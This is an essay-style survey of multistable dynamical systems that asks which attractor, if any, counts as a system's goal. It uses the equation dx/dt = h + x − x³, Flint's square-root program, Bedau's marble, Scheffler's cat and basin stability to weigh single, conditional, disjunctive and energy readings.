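# Systems with Several Attractors and Which End State Counts as Their Goal

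## Attractors, basins and what it means for a system to have a goal

A dynamical system is anything whose state changes over time according to a fixed rule, such as a swinging pendulum, a living cell or a computer program running in a loop. Many of these systems settle down if left alone. The pendulum, for example, comes to rest at the bottom of its arc wherever it began. Biologists and philosophers noticed long ago that this settling resembles the pursuit of a goal, and some theories identify a system's goal with the state it reliably moves towards. Those theories are easiest to apply when there is only one such state. Many systems have several, and the starting point or a push along the way determines which one they reach. It is then unclear whether the system has one goal, several or none.

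### One equation, two end states

A single equation is enough to introduce the vocabulary:

dx/dt = h + x − x³

Here x is a number that describes the system completely, dx/dt is the rate at which x changes, and h is a constant push from outside. The state space, the set of all states the system can be in, is the line of real numbers. When h is zero, the rate of change is x − x³, or x(1 − x)(1 + x), so x stays constant only at −1, 0 and +1.

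Everywhere else the sign of the rate gives the direction of movement. Start at 0.1. The rate is 0.1 − 0.001 = 0.099, which is positive, so x grows. At 0.5 the rate is 0.375 and x is growing faster. Past about 0.58 the cubed term starts to catch up. By 0.9 the rate has dropped to 0.171 and by 0.99 to about 0.02, and x creeps towards 1 without overshooting, because the rate falls to zero there. (From a start above 1, say at 2, the rate is 2 − 8 = −6, and x falls back towards 1 from the other side.) Now start at −0.1. Every number in the calculation changes sign and nothing else changes: the rate is −0.099, x falls, and it closes in on −1. The exact solution gives these positions:

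| Time | Start at 0.1 | Start at −0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | −0.100 |
| 1 | 0.264 | −0.264 |
| 2 | 0.596 | −0.596 |
| 3 | 0.896 | −0.896 |
| 5 | 0.998 | −0.998 |

The values +1 and −1 are attractors. An attractor is a state, or small set of states, that the system moves to and stays in from all nearby starting points. Zero is also a resting state, but it isn't an attractor, because even the slightest displacement from it grows. An attractor's basin of attraction is the set of all starting states from which the system ends there. The basin of +1 is all the positive numbers, and the basin of −1 is all the negative numbers. The basin boundary, the set of states that separates one basin from another, is the single point 0. Starting the system closer to the boundary delays its arrival but doesn't change which attractor it reaches. From 0.001, it reaches the neighbourhood of +1 about 4.6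 time units later than it does from 0.1.

A system with several attractors under the same fixed conditions is multistable, and one with exactly two is bistable. The conditions must be fixed because changing them can move the attractors and the boundary between their basins. If h is 0.2, the boundary moves to about −0.21, so the start at −0.1 now leads to the upper attractor, which has moved to about 1.09.

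The equation describes motion like that of a ball rolling through syrup over a landscape with two valleys and a hill between them. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Attractors* compares attractors to lakes and each basin to the land that drains into one of them. An attractor need not be a single point. It can be a whole cycle, such as the regular swing that the pendulum of a spring-driven clock settles into from many different starts.

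Boundaries between basins can be much more complicated than a point on a line. Daza, Wagemakers and Sanjuán (2024), in *Multistability and unpredictability*, describe a toy pendulum that swings over three magnets marked "yes", "no" and "maybe". The equations of motion are deterministic, so the release point determines the answer, but almost nobody could predict it because the basins have fractal boundaries, with fine structure at every scale. When a boundary is smooth, measuring the release point ten times more precisely makes the prediction ten times better. When it is fractal, the prediction may improve only twofold or threefold, and in extreme cases not at all.

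### Why an attractor looks like a goal

The idea that a system's goals can be identified from its behaviour goes back to cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of control and feedback in machines and animals. Its best-known philosophical defender was Ernest Nagel. As Okasha (2022) recounts in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, Nagel's account rests on two marks of goal-directedness, plasticity and persistence. A system shows plasticity when it reaches the same outcome from different starting points and by different routes, and persistence when it adjusts its behaviour to compensate for disturbances. Nagel's standard example was the water content of mammalian blood, which stays near 90%. Drinking raises it and sweating lowers it. The kidneys remove water from the blood and the muscles release water into it, each at a rate that depends on the current level, and together they restore it.

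Attractors account for both plasticity and persistence. In the equation, the system reaches +1 from every positive start, which is plasticity, and returns to +1 after being knocked down to 0.3, which is persistence. It does not return if it is knocked down to −0.3, because that is outside the basin. The basin boundary therefore gives a precise meaning to Nagel's statement that a system compensates only "within limits", which he had to leave vague. *Laws, Causation and Dynamics at Different Levels* (2014) formalizes part of this idea by requiring that an individual that enters its goal state stay there permanently and that the goal not change afterwards. But staying in a state is only half of what makes that state an attractor, since a system placed exactly at 0 also stays there, and 0 is not an attractor.

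Alex Flint, writing about artificial intelligence in *The ground of optimization*, uses the same ideas to define an optimizing system. Such a physical system tends to evolve from any point in a broad basin towards a small set of target configurations, despite perturbations along the way. This target set contains the end states that count as success. A team of builders shut in with materials and a blueprint qualifies, because the team would rebuild a wall that someone removed overnight. Billiard balls in motion do not qualify, because moving one ball changes where they all stop. A bottle cap that keeps water in a bottle doesn't either, because its target set is as large as its basin and a molecule that gets out has no tendency to return.

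Flint's opening example is a short program that computes the square root of two by starting from a guess x and repeatedly stepping downhill on the function (x² − 2)². The program is bistable, though Flint presents it as having a single target, 1.41421, which it reaches from any number the variable can hold, even if the guess is overwritten while the program is running. The downhill direction is proportional to 2x − x³, which is the equation above with h = 0, stretched so that the attractors sit at plus and minus 1.41421. If the guess is overwritten with −1, the program converges to the negative root. If it is overwritten with 0, the program stays there because the slope is zero. With the step size Flint gives, a guess larger than about 22.4 sends the program off towards infinity.

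Flint's definition of an optimizing system includes some systems that are not goal-directed agents, such as a tree growing to its full height. Francis Heylighen makes a stronger claim in *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*. He proposes that a goal is an attractor far from equilibrium, and argues that the older criteria, including plasticity and persistence, all follow from this. The system automatically compensates for disturbances as long as they leave it in the same basin, which requires neither intention nor any influence of the future on the past.

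### The marble in the bowl

Heylighen's words "far from equilibrium" are there to deal with a very old counterexample. The philosopher Mark Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, gives it in its plainest form. Put a marble anywhere on the inside of a bowl and it ends up at the bottom, so its behaviour is plastic. Flick it and it comes back, so its behaviour is persistent. By the two traditional tests the marble has the goal of being at the bottom of the bowl, and hardly anyone believes that it does. A pendulum coming to rest passes the tests too. Bedau calls the task of excluding such cases while keeping the blood and the kidneys the equilibrium problem. ("Equilibrium" in this argument means any steady condition a system returns to, including the water level of blood. It is a wider notion than the physicist's.)

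Nagel thought the marble was too simple to have a goal, and looked for an extra condition on the mechanism. Bedau rejects six candidates, some because a pendulum or a marble in a bowl still meets them, and others because they exclude systems that do have goals. A pendulum meets the requirement of at least two independent variables if its bob hangs from a rubber band whose length varies with the temperature. It meets the requirement of two independent restoring forces if the bob is steel and there is a magnet under it. Requiring the two forces to be coordinated excludes the pendulum with the magnet, but it also excludes the regulation of water in the blood, since the kidneys and the muscles each respond to the water level and not to one another. Requiring the disturbing forces to be independent of the restoring forces also excludes goal-directed systems, because in a working one the restoring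 forces balance the disturbing forces.

Nagel's later version required this balance to come from the way the system is built, as it does in a steam engine with a governor, which stops regulating itself if the governor is disconnected. A bowl meets this condition too, since it stops regulating if someone smashes it. If the link between disturbance and correction must be complicated, Bedau supplies such links with coupled pendulums, an electromagnet powered by a distant waterfall, and a rubber band whose temperature depends on the traffic on the Golden Gate Bridge.

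This is convincing against conditions that count parts or forces. It is weaker against conditions on the path a system takes, because all of these contraptions, however elaborate, swing until they stop. Watson (2023), in *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems*, requires that a system go around an obstacle, moving away from the goal for a while in order to reach it later. No marble does this; one in a shallow hollow stays there even if there is a deeper hollow over the ridge. The equation also fails this test because its state only moves downhill, so on Watson's view neither +1 nor −1 would be a goal.

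Other writers require the system to maintain itself. Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, suggest imagining the system placed at a random spot in its normal surroundings and asking whether it can maintain itself and reproduce. Most organisms can. A marble can't, and neither can a kidney, which has to be connected in the right place, so Nagel's favourite example counts only as part of an animal that has goals. Bourrat and Barron offer the test as a way to find candidates and do not say that every candidate has goals. *A Matter of Time* (2026) also ties goal-directedness to the upkeep of a living organization, and treats returning to an attractor as insufficient for a full account of agency. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, still describe goals as attractors, though transient ones that belong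 to an organism's self-maintenance.

Okasha doubts that any condition on outward behaviour can define what it is to have a goal. A salmon swimming towards the stream where it hatched has a goal even if the stream has dried up and there is no end state for it to settle into. Okasha prefers to define having a goal by an inner state that represents the goal and helps cause the behaviour. I think the salmon is a harder problem for attractor theories than the marble.

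The theory wrongly counts the marble as having a goal, which a further condition might fix. It also wrongly excludes the salmon, and adding conditions cannot fix that because they can only rule out more cases.

### Energy, degrees and value

Heylighen's own answer to the marble example is that a marble needs no energy to stay at the bottom of a bowl. Busseniers, Veloz and Heylighen (2021), in *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms*, reserve the word "goal" for states that take continuing work to reach and maintain. They compare a leaf, which goes wherever the wind blows, with a sailing boat, which can use the same wind to zigzag against it.

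Heylighen's condition excludes the marble, but it admits the whirlpool in a draining bathtub, which lasts only as long as water keeps flowing in. The whirlpool seems to have no goal, and Bedau mentions it as a thing with no interests of its own. The condition may also exclude too much. *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (Cool, Hartl and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in Lenia, a computer simulation in which patterns glide across a grid and hold their shape. Three of the four patterns tested tended to turn away from parts of the grid that had been blanked out so that no information from there could reach them, although nobody had built in a mechanism for this. Heylighen's condition rules these patterns out whatever they do, because Lenia has no quantity that plays the part of energy.

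Cool and colleagues prefer to put every system on a single scale of goal-directedness, including a ball in a bowl. Flint similarly treats a ball in a valley as a weak optimizing system. Adding a robot that lifts the ball over barriers makes a stronger one, because the combination withstands more kinds of disturbance. Levin and Resnik (2026), in *Mind Everywhere*, hold that the lower grades of goal-directedness need only persistence and plasticity, and they count a household thermostat as an agent. Nagel worried that a concept covering nearly every process distinguishes nothing. A scale does distinguish between processes, so this worry is much weaker once someone says how to measure the degrees. Bedau raises a second objection that is harder to answer. A broken thermostat that holds a room at 35 degrees is persistent and plastic with respect to 35 degrees, so if the attractor is the goal,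 the thermostat has not failed at anything.

Bedau's own view is that the marble has no goal because its behaviour has no value. Suppose an animal had a marble in a bowl as its organ of balance. The marble would roll exactly as before, but the organ would have a function and belong to a goal-directed system, because its behaviour would be good for the animal. On this view, studying the dynamics alone could not settle which systems have goals. Bedau claims only that value is necessary for having a goal. The view still needs an account of why plants have interests and whirlpools don't, but it can explain malfunction, which is difficult to explain with purely dynamical theories.

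Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in the mathematical theory of AI alignment, raised a different objection to Flint's definition. Kosoy argued that the words "despite perturbations" add nothing to the idea of an attractor, since a disturbance that leaves a system in its basin cannot change where it ends up, but objected mainly that the definition omits learning. For Kosoy, an agent can steer many different environments towards an outcome without knowing in advance which one it is in, whereas a ball can do this only in its own valley. Without that requirement, Kosoy argued, a theory of dangerous optimizers would have to cover pandemics and runaway global warming along with AI, although the remedies have little in common. Flint does separate optimizing systems from goal-directed agents, but Kosoy complained that the essay never explains the difference, and learning is a plausible candidate for it.

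### When there is more than one attractor

None of these replies settles which root is the square-root program's goal. Both end states are attractors, and each passes the tests of plasticity and persistence within its own basin. The basins are mirror images, so comparing their sizes, which physicists do with a measure called basin stability, gives no reason to prefer one root. The programmer wanted the positive root, but that is the programmer's goal rather than the program's.

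Flint allows a target set to have several members. One example is a ball in a valley with several low points, where a push may change which one the ball reaches. A push also changes where billiard balls come to rest, but Flint takes that as a reason not to call the billiard table an optimizing system. Flint treats the two cases differently because the valley's low points are grouped into one target set and the billiard balls' resting positions are not. Someone has to choose the grouping before applying the definition. So when a system has several attractors, is its goal one of them, a different one in each basin, any of them, or some quantity that decreases on the way to every one?

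## One goal, several goals or an either-or goal

A ball starts on A's side of a valley with two hollows, A and B, separated by a low ridge. As it rolls down, someone knocks it over the ridge, and it comes to rest in B. Did the ball fail to reach its goal?

On the single-goal reading, one attractor is the goal and arriving at any other is failure. If A is the goal, the ball failed when it was knocked into B's basin and settled at B. On the conditional-goals reading, the system has a different goal in each basin, so the knock replaced the goal of reaching A with the goal of reaching B, which the ball achieved. On the disjunctive reading, the system's one goal is to be in A or B, and the knock did not change it. On the energy reading, the goal is to lower one quantity (for the ball, its height), and the attractors are that quantity's local minima. All four readings fit the ball's path equally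 well, so recording the path in more detail would not help to choose between them.

### The case for each reading

The argument for a single goal starts from the premise that a system has a goal only if it can fail to reach it. A system that always settles into some attractor can fail only if at least one of its attractors is not the goal. This is plausible, but it does not show that the system has exactly one goal. For that, the argument also needs the premise that something about the system singles out one attractor from the rest.

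The further premise is the weak point. A and B do equally well on the tests of plasticity and persistence, so a theory that defines goals by those tests gives no reason to choose one over the other. The usual response is to appeal to the designer's intention or, for organisms, to natural selection. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, explains why defenders of behavioural theories won't appeal to the designer. They want to explain goals without mentioning purposes, and an intention is a purpose. The intention may also differ from what the machine does. Tugby cites an example from the cyberneticists Arturo Rosenblueth and Norbert Wiener of a weapon whose organization makes it target innocent people, against its designer's wishes. If the weapon pursues them persistently and by various routes, anyone who says "it failed to pursue its real goal" is describing what the designer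 wanted.

The conditional-goals reading uses only facts about the system. Its first premise is that a system's goal at any moment is the outcome towards which it would correct its course at that moment. Its second is that the ball would correct towards A on one side of the ridge and towards B on the other. The goal therefore changes at the ridge. A change of goal is not odd in itself. In *The ground of optimization*, Flint imagines a robot whose task is to get a ball to the bottom of a valley. If a sign in its code is flipped, the robot carries the ball to the top instead. Flint describes this as the same kind of system with a new target set, and calls a system retargetable if a microscopic change is enough to give it a new target set.

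If a system's goal is whatever its present basin leads to, moving into the wrong basin never counts as failure. Suppose a hiker making for a summit slips, slides past the point of no return and ends up at the foot of a gully. On this reading, the hiker acquired the goal of lying there during the slide, and then achieved it. A defender could say that goals change only when the mechanism changes, as the robot's code did, and not when the system merely moves. But a knock over the ridge merely moves the ball, so the reading would no longer explain the case it was meant to explain.

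The disjunctive reading rests on the idea that a goal is whatever stays the same when disturbances change everything else. Knocks change the ball's route, its arrival time and the hollow it ends in, but as long as it stays in the valley, it still ends in one of the hollows. On this reading, its goal is therefore to end in any one of them.

Flint's definition allows a system with several end states to have a single either-or goal. The target set may have many members, as it does for a ball in a valley with several low points, and after a perturbation the system must still tend towards the *same* set. Cutting branches off a young tree changes the shape it grows into, but the tree still reaches one of the many shapes in which it is as large as it can be. Flint says that a system dies when it leaves the outer rim of its whole basin, but gives no special status to crossing a ridge between two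 low points. Flint obscures this choice in one remark by equating the target set with what dynamical systems theory calls an attractor. In a valley with several low points, each low point is an attractor by itself, and the target set is a collection of attractors.

### Can a system miss an either-or goal?

If "A or B" can be a goal, so can "A or B or C", and so on until the list includes every attractor. A system with a finite number of states and a fixed rule that determines the next state from the present one cannot miss that goal, however badly it is built. If it has N states, it must repeat one within N steps. Since the same state always has the same successor, the system then stays in one loop forever, and that loop is an attractor on the list.

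W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics, thought that a system settling into equilibrium was already a kind of selection. In a passage reproduced in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Principle of Self-Organization*, he argues that most states of a system are not equilibria, so a system that goes to equilibrium moves from many possible states to a few. In that sense, it rejects some states and keeps others.

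Some systems take many starting states to a few end states and others do not, as two rules for the digits 0 to 9 show. Under the rule "square the digit and keep the last digit of the result", 3 goes to 9 and then to 1, where it stays, and 2 goes to 4 and then to 6, where it stays. The digits 1, 3, 7 and 9 end at 1, while 2, 4, 6 and 8 end at 6, and 0 and 5 never move, so ten starting states lead to four end states. Under the rule "add 3 and keep the last digit", 0 goes to 3, 6, 9, 2, 5, 8, 1, 4, 7 and back to 0. All ten digits are in this loop, so the rule never narrows the set of possible states.

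Flint's requirement that the target set be small compared with the basin excludes the adding rule. It also turns the question into one of degree, which calls for a measure. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed one that depends on how a system, or the person describing it, ranks the possible outcomes:

bits = log₂ (number of possible outcomes ÷ number at least as good as the one reached)

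Suppose there are 2²⁰ equally likely end states, which is about a million. A system that reliably reaches a single target state scores 20 bits. If eight end states count as success, the score falls to log₂(2²⁰/2³) = 17 bits. If half of them count, the score is one bit. If they all count, the score is zero, as it should be for a goal that no system can miss. The squaring rule scores log₂(10/4), or about 1.3 bits, and the adding rule scores zero.

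The ranking also allows a compromise between one goal and eight. If the eight states are ranked from best to worst, a system that ends in the third best scores 20 − log₂3, or about 18.4 bits, which counts as a partial success. Kosoy made a similar point in a review of Flint's essay, saying that a target set divides states only into good and bad when a graded scale would be more natural.

Three bits is a small penalty, however, and the formula sets no limit on how many alternatives can be added. Yudkowsky also has a stricter condition, which is that attributing a goal to a system must shorten the total description of what the system does. Naming one state out of 2²⁰ takes 20 bits and saves 20 bits each time the system arrives there, so the total description is the same length after one run and shorter after two. Naming eight arbitrary states takes about 145 bits, because there are roughly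 2¹⁴⁵ ways to choose them. Each run then saves 17 bits, so the total description becomes shorter only with the ninth run. If the eight states share a property that can be stated briefly, such as being the low points of a valley, naming them takes only as many bits as stating that property.

The same accounting handles goals that someone picks after seeing the outcome. *Defining optimization* notes that one could call the exact outcome of any process its goal. Specifying such a goal takes as much information as it saves in describing the outcome.

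Requiring the target set to be small and easy to describe does not justify Flint's verdict that a table of moving billiard balls is not an optimizing system. The balls always stop, the states in which every ball is still make up a tiny part of the table's possible states, and "every ball is still" is a very short description. If the low points of the valley can form one target set, so can these states. Flint could exclude the billiard table by requiring a return to the same particular configuration, but that would also exclude the valley and the tree.

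The measure has two further limits for systems with several attractors. First, the score depends on what one would have expected without any optimizing, and the calculation assumed equally likely end states. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* therefore includes a default distribution, interpreted as beliefs about the outcome if nobody acts or if someone takes a default action. That default is hard to specify for a ball in a valley, since nobody is acting in the first place. Second, the score doesn't reflect the structure of the space. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay observed that finding the highest of many peaks seems a greater feat than climbing a single hill, even if both summits are equally improbable. Yudkowsky replied that the measure was never meant to describe that structure. A system that crosses every ridge to reach A therefore gets the same score as one that reaches A because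 there are no ridges, so one can't tell from the score whether a system overcame several attractors or had only one.

### The cat at the mousehole

In 1963 the philosopher Israel Scheffler raised what he called the difficulty of multiple goals against theories that identify goals from behaviour. In his example, a cat crouches in front of a mousehole and no mouse comes out. The crouching fits the goal of catching a mouse, but it also fits the goal of catching a bird, and since the cat catches nothing, we can't tell from the outcome which goal it had.

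The obvious fix is to ask what the cat would have done if a mouse had appeared. It would have chased the mouse, and kept chasing when the mouse dodged. In terms of attractors, this means replacing the single path the system took with a map of its basins, which shows where the system would end up from every starting state.

Tugby doubts that the repair works, because philosophers have tried the same thing with dispositions such as fragility and have met one counterexample after another. Suppose the cat's owner would put down some salmon as soon as a mouse appeared. The cat would turn to the salmon and not catch the mouse, even though catching the mouse was its goal. Philosophers call an interference that removes a disposition just as the test begins a fink. One can require the cat's relevant inner properties to stay the same during the test, but other interferences don't change an animal's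 inner properties. A bird of prey confused by strange shadows may wound its victims every time and never kill them, so judging its goal by what it would do gives the wrong answer, that its goal is to wound.

Adding "if there are no obstacles" does not help either, because nobody could list all the obstacles. If an obstacle is instead defined as anything that prevents the outcome, the claim becomes that the cat would catch the mouse unless something prevented it, which is true of any cat and any mouse.

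Scheffler's follow-up is the most difficult case for systems with several attractors. A cat crouching at a mouse hole would go for a bowl of cream if one were within range, so by the counterfactual test it also has the goal of getting cream. A complete map of the basins would describe everything the system would do, but it would include both the mouse and the cream without singling out either as the goal. Tugby instead treats goal-directedness as a real power of the system, one that explains what the system would do and can exist without ever succeeding. This accounts for failure, but it does not obviously reduce the number of goals, since a cat with the power to pursue mice presumably also has the power to pursue cream.

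Calling the goal "mouse or cream" raises a problem that Jerry Fodor found in theories of what thoughts are about, and which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* describes. Suppose that a brain state occurs when its owner sees a dog and also, in bad light, when the owner sees a fox. One would like to say that the state means "dog" and that the fox caused a mistake. But if a state means whatever causes it, this one means "dog or fox", and the thought about the fox was correct. In the same way, an either-or goal turns every mistaken end state into a success, which is why the triviality objection is so hard to answer.

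Some philosophers reply that only causes under normal conditions determine what the state means, and that foxes do not trigger it in good light. Fodor answered that one could equally take poor light as the standard, and say that the state means "dog" in good light and "dog or fox" in poor light. This is close to the conditional-goals reading, with lighting in place of basins of attraction.

Fodor's own solution, asymmetric dependence, is more useful to someone who wants a single goal. On this account, the state means "dog" even though foxes also trigger it, because foxes trigger it only because dogs do. Breaking the link with dogs would also break the link with foxes, but not vice versa. Applied to attractors, the proposal would be that A is the goal and B an error if the system tends to end in B only because it tends to end in A, and not the other way round.

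Fodor's condition could favour one attractor over another only where the other exists as its by-product. In the equation dx/dt = h + x − x³, setting h below about −0.385 removes the upper attractor and leaves the lower one, and setting it above 0.385 does the reverse. Neither attractor depends on the other, so neither is an error. In the program that finds the square root of two, replacing the 2 with a 3 moves both roots together, and the dependence is symmetric. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar failure of the condition for jadeite and nephrite, two minerals that people once could not tell apart and called jade. Whatever stops one of them from triggering the thought of jade also stops the other.

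### Pushing the system across the boundary

A more practical test is to let the system settle in A, move it slightly past the boundary into B's basin, and see whether it returns. A ball on its own would not, but a robot whose job is to keep the ball in A would climb over the ridge and fetch it. It seems natural to say that the ball and robot together have A as their goal, but that the ball alone does not.

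Strictly speaking, no system can pass this test. The basin of B is the set of states from which the system ends in B, so if the ball and robot return to A, the push never took them out of A's basin. It only moved the ball across a line that would have been the boundary if the robot had not been there. A return shows that the basins drawn for the ball's position alone are not the basins of the whole system. The same is true of the square-root program. If we add a line of code that replaces any negative guess with its positive counterpart, the program returns to the positive root after someone overwrites the guess with −1, because the negative attractor no longer exists. The result of the test therefore depends on which variables the tester treats as the system's position and on what the push disturbs. If the tester reverses a sign in the robot's code, the ball will not come back.

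A system that stays in B may have a goal elsewhere that it is unable to reach. A hiker with a broken leg does not climb back to the path, but still wants to reach the summit. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, describe a method by Everitt and colleagues that tries to separate ability from willingness. It estimates an agent's abilities in controlled conditions, works out the best performance possible with those abilities, and compares the agent's actual performance with that standard. This could distinguish the injured hiker from an indifferent one, provided that the tester has already identified the summit as a possible goal.

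Staying in B also supports the conditional-goals reading and the disjunctive reading equally. Separating them takes a different test, such as blocking the way into B while the system is heading there. A system with the means to turn to A should do so if its goal is "A or B", but should keep trying to get into B if its goal in this basin is B alone. A ball does neither and rests against the barrier. For something that simple, the two readings may imply the same behavior.

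### Two hard cases

The homeostat, a machine that Ashby built in the 1940s, seems to choose among its own attractors. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Homeostat* describes how it responds when an experimenter drives a critical variable away from its essential values: it changes its own structure in steps, and comes to rest only when it has found a behaviour that keeps the variable within limits. Ashby called such a system ultrastable. Lecture slides by Di Paolo (2006) explain the design as a second feedback loop on top of the ordinary one. When the variable reaches a critical value, the second loop switches the parameters, and the machine then moves according to different dynamics. (Ashby used "multistable" for a system composed of ultrastable parts, which is not its usual meaning.)

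In a toy version of the machine, x obeys dx/dt = ax, and a has ten possible settings, six positive and four negative. The machine steps to the next setting on the list whenever x stays outside the range from −1 to 1. With a positive setting, x grows until it leaves the range and the machine steps on. With a negative one, x returns towards zero and the stepping stops. The machine therefore has four resting configurations, one for each negative setting, and its starting place on the list determines which one it reaches. If an experimenter then reverses the wiring, so that the old setting makes x grow, the machine steps on until it reaches a different setting that brings x back towards zero, rather than restoring the old configuration.

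None of the four is a candidate for a single goal. On the conditional-goals reading, the machine's goal changes at every step, which doesn't explain why it steps only when x is out of range. The disjunctive reading fits well because any setting that keeps x within limits will do. The machine can also fail to reach this goal. If all ten settings were positive, it would step through the list forever with x out of range, which is a settled pattern of a kind but not a success. The limits are a physical part of the machine, so no outside observer has to decide which resting configurations belong together, as someone must for a plain ball in a valley.

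*When the goal is to generate a series of activities* (Koglin, Sándor and Gros, 2019) describes the other hard case, a simulated robot arm with three slowly moving objects within its reach. When the arm is far from the objects, friction drains its energy and it settles onto one of them. After it has followed the object for a while, the friction term changes sign, and the arm gains energy, breaks away and wanders irregularly until it settles again. Each object is therefore an attractor only for a time. Koglin and colleagues present a balanced distribution of activities as the primary goal, rather than success at any one of them.

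Their figures only modestly support that description. In three versions of the friction rule, the arm spent 44%, 69% and 44% of its time following an object, but it next followed a different object in only 17%, 7% and 14% of cases. A random choice among three objects would give 67%. The arm mostly returned to the object it had just left, though it switched more often when there were more objects. Over a long run, each object gets an equal share of the time because the equations treat all three alike, but the arm does nothing to keep the shares equal. If an experimenter held one object out of reach for an hour, the arm would not make up the lost time afterwards, because none of its variables records which object it has visited.

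Balance is therefore not the arm's goal by the test of persistence. Leaving and re-engaging is a better candidate, because the arm resumes that pattern after a disturbance. Koglin and colleagues mention a possible extension in which an object would begin to repel the arm once the arm had reached it. Such an arm might have variety as a goal in a fuller sense. The answer also depends on how long one watches. The arm has one object as its target in a short recording, and the conditional-goals reading describes this well. Over a longer recording, the arm doesn't stay with any one object, and only the whole pattern of approach and departure is stable. That pattern became a regular cycle when there was a single stationary object.

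### Whether there is a fact of the matter

Perhaps the readings are only ways of describing a system, and none is more correct than the others. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held a similar view about minds. As Okasha summarizes it, asking whether an animal's behaviour really stems from beliefs and desires is a mistake, and the only question is whether it helps to treat the animal as if it had them. On this view, the best reading of the ball depends on what the observer knows. Someone who knows which side of the ridge the ball is on, and expects no more knocks, does best with the conditional-goals reading, because it predicts which hollow the ball will end in. Someone who expects many knocks can predict only that the ball will end in one hollow or the other. Yudkowsky similarly concludes that talking about goals is worthwhile when an observer can predict the outcome but not the steps, and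 that a mind powerful enough to calculate the steps might not need to.

In 2024 MacDermott and colleagues quantified this idea. Under their definition, which Rajcic and Søgaard quote, a decision is goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that one can predict it well by assuming that it optimizes that function. A mouse in a maze scores lowest for the goal of reaching the cheese if it turns at random, and highest if it always makes the single best turn. They also proved that a system is never goal-directed towards a utility function that it cannot affect. The goal of ending in some loop or other therefore scores zero, as it does when measured in Yudkowsky's bits. One can score a system separately for the goals "A" and "A or B". When the utility function is unknown, the method searches a class of functions for the one that fits best, but somebody has to choose the class or the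 variables that it covers.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. Their main argument is that a goal can be described more or less finely, and an observer often cannot tell from behaviour which description is right. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece, any cheese or anything that stops its hunger, and a tennis player may want to win or to win by a certain margin. Any goal can be made into a different one by adding another condition. They also describe a case where a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Random and optimal behaviour then look the same, and whether the mouse counts as goal-directed depends on how the modeller writes down its choices.

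Rajcic and Søgaard tested whether a network's goal can be read from its weights. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from the weights which task a network had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence that goals leave no readable trace, because the networks were very simple and, as Rajcic and Søgaard concede, the limits of the classifiers might explain the result.

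The argument about fineness of description repeats the point of Scheffler's cat example. It succeeds against anyone who hopes to find *the* goal in behaviour, but it is much weaker against a score defined relative to a chosen utility function and set of situations. Once those are fixed, how well the function predicts the behaviour is a matter of fact, as is the position of a basin boundary. Rajcic and Søgaard accept such measures as practical tools if their users state the assumptions.

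Okasha, who prefers to define a goal by an inner representation of it, adds that if goal-directed processes turn out not to share such a representation, people are probably projecting goals onto nature. For a system with several attractors, finding such a representation would be a way to decide what its goal is, provided that it represents an end state. It may instead represent something else, such as progress. Rajcic and Søgaard point to a study by El-Gaby and colleagues in which cells in the brains of mice encoded progress through a task, and a mouse could track that progress without representing any particular end.

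The square-root program is easier to inspect than a mouse. Its code contains the function (x² − 2)² and an instruction to adjust x to reduce it. The code doesn't contain either root, alone or in a list. If anything inside the program represents a goal, it is reducing the value of that function, which favours the energy reading over the other three.

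## Basin size as a measure of which end state a system favours

Unlike the square-root program, whose two basins are mirror images, most systems with several attractors end in one of them more often than in the others. One might argue that the system favours that attractor, and that the attractor is therefore its goal. Testing this argument requires measuring basins. The usual measure is basin stability, which Menck, Heitzig and colleagues (2013) proposed in *How basin stability complements the linear-stability paradigm*.

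### A probability that depends on the choice of starts

The basin stability of an attractor A is the probability that a start or disturbance drawn from a stated distribution leads to A. If ρ(x) is the density of that distribution and B(A) is the basin of A, then

S(A) = ∫ ρ(x) dx, taken over all x in B(A)

The value is 1 if practically every starting state leads to attractor A and 0 if practically none does. The system's equations determine the basin but not the density, so someone has to choose the density. *Potentials and Limits to Basin Stability Estimation* (Schultz, Menck and colleagues, 2016) treats it as a summary of what people know about which disturbances are likely.

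An attractor's basin stability can depend heavily on the range of starting states chosen. For example, when h is 0.2, the equation dx/dt = h + x − x³ has attractors at about −0.88 and 1.09, with the basin boundary at about −0.21. If every start between −2 and 2 is equally likely, the upper basin covers 2.21 of the 4 units, so the upper attractor has a basin stability of 0.55. If the starts are instead spread evenly between −2 and 0, the lower basin covers 1.79 of the 2 units, so the lower attractor has a basin stability of 0.90.

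| Starts drawn uniformly from | Ends at 1.09 | Ends at −0.88 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| −2 to 2 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| −10 to 10 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| −2 to 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

We can't say which basin is larger here without a density, because both are infinitely long. A uniform density isn't neutral, because it depends on the variable used to describe the system. If we described the same system by the cube of x and drew that number uniformly from −8 to 8, we would cover the same states as in the second row but find the two attractors almost equally likely.

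Menck and colleagues point out that a basin's volume can represent either the likelihood of arriving at a state or the likelihood of returning to it after a random disturbance, and they call the two almost equivalent. Arrival and return correspond to Nagel's plasticity and persistence, so basin stability seems to measure both. But the two likelihoods are equal only if the same probability density describes the starting states and the disturbances. If a system can start anywhere but is later disturbed only slightly, each attractor has two different basin stabilities, one for arrival and one for return.

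### Estimating it by sampling

For most systems nobody can calculate the integral, but anyone with a simulation can estimate it. Schultz and colleagues give the procedure:

1. Draw N starting states independently from the chosen density.
2. Run the system from each one until it is clear where it ends.
3. Count the number M of runs that end in A.
4. Take M/N as the estimate of S.

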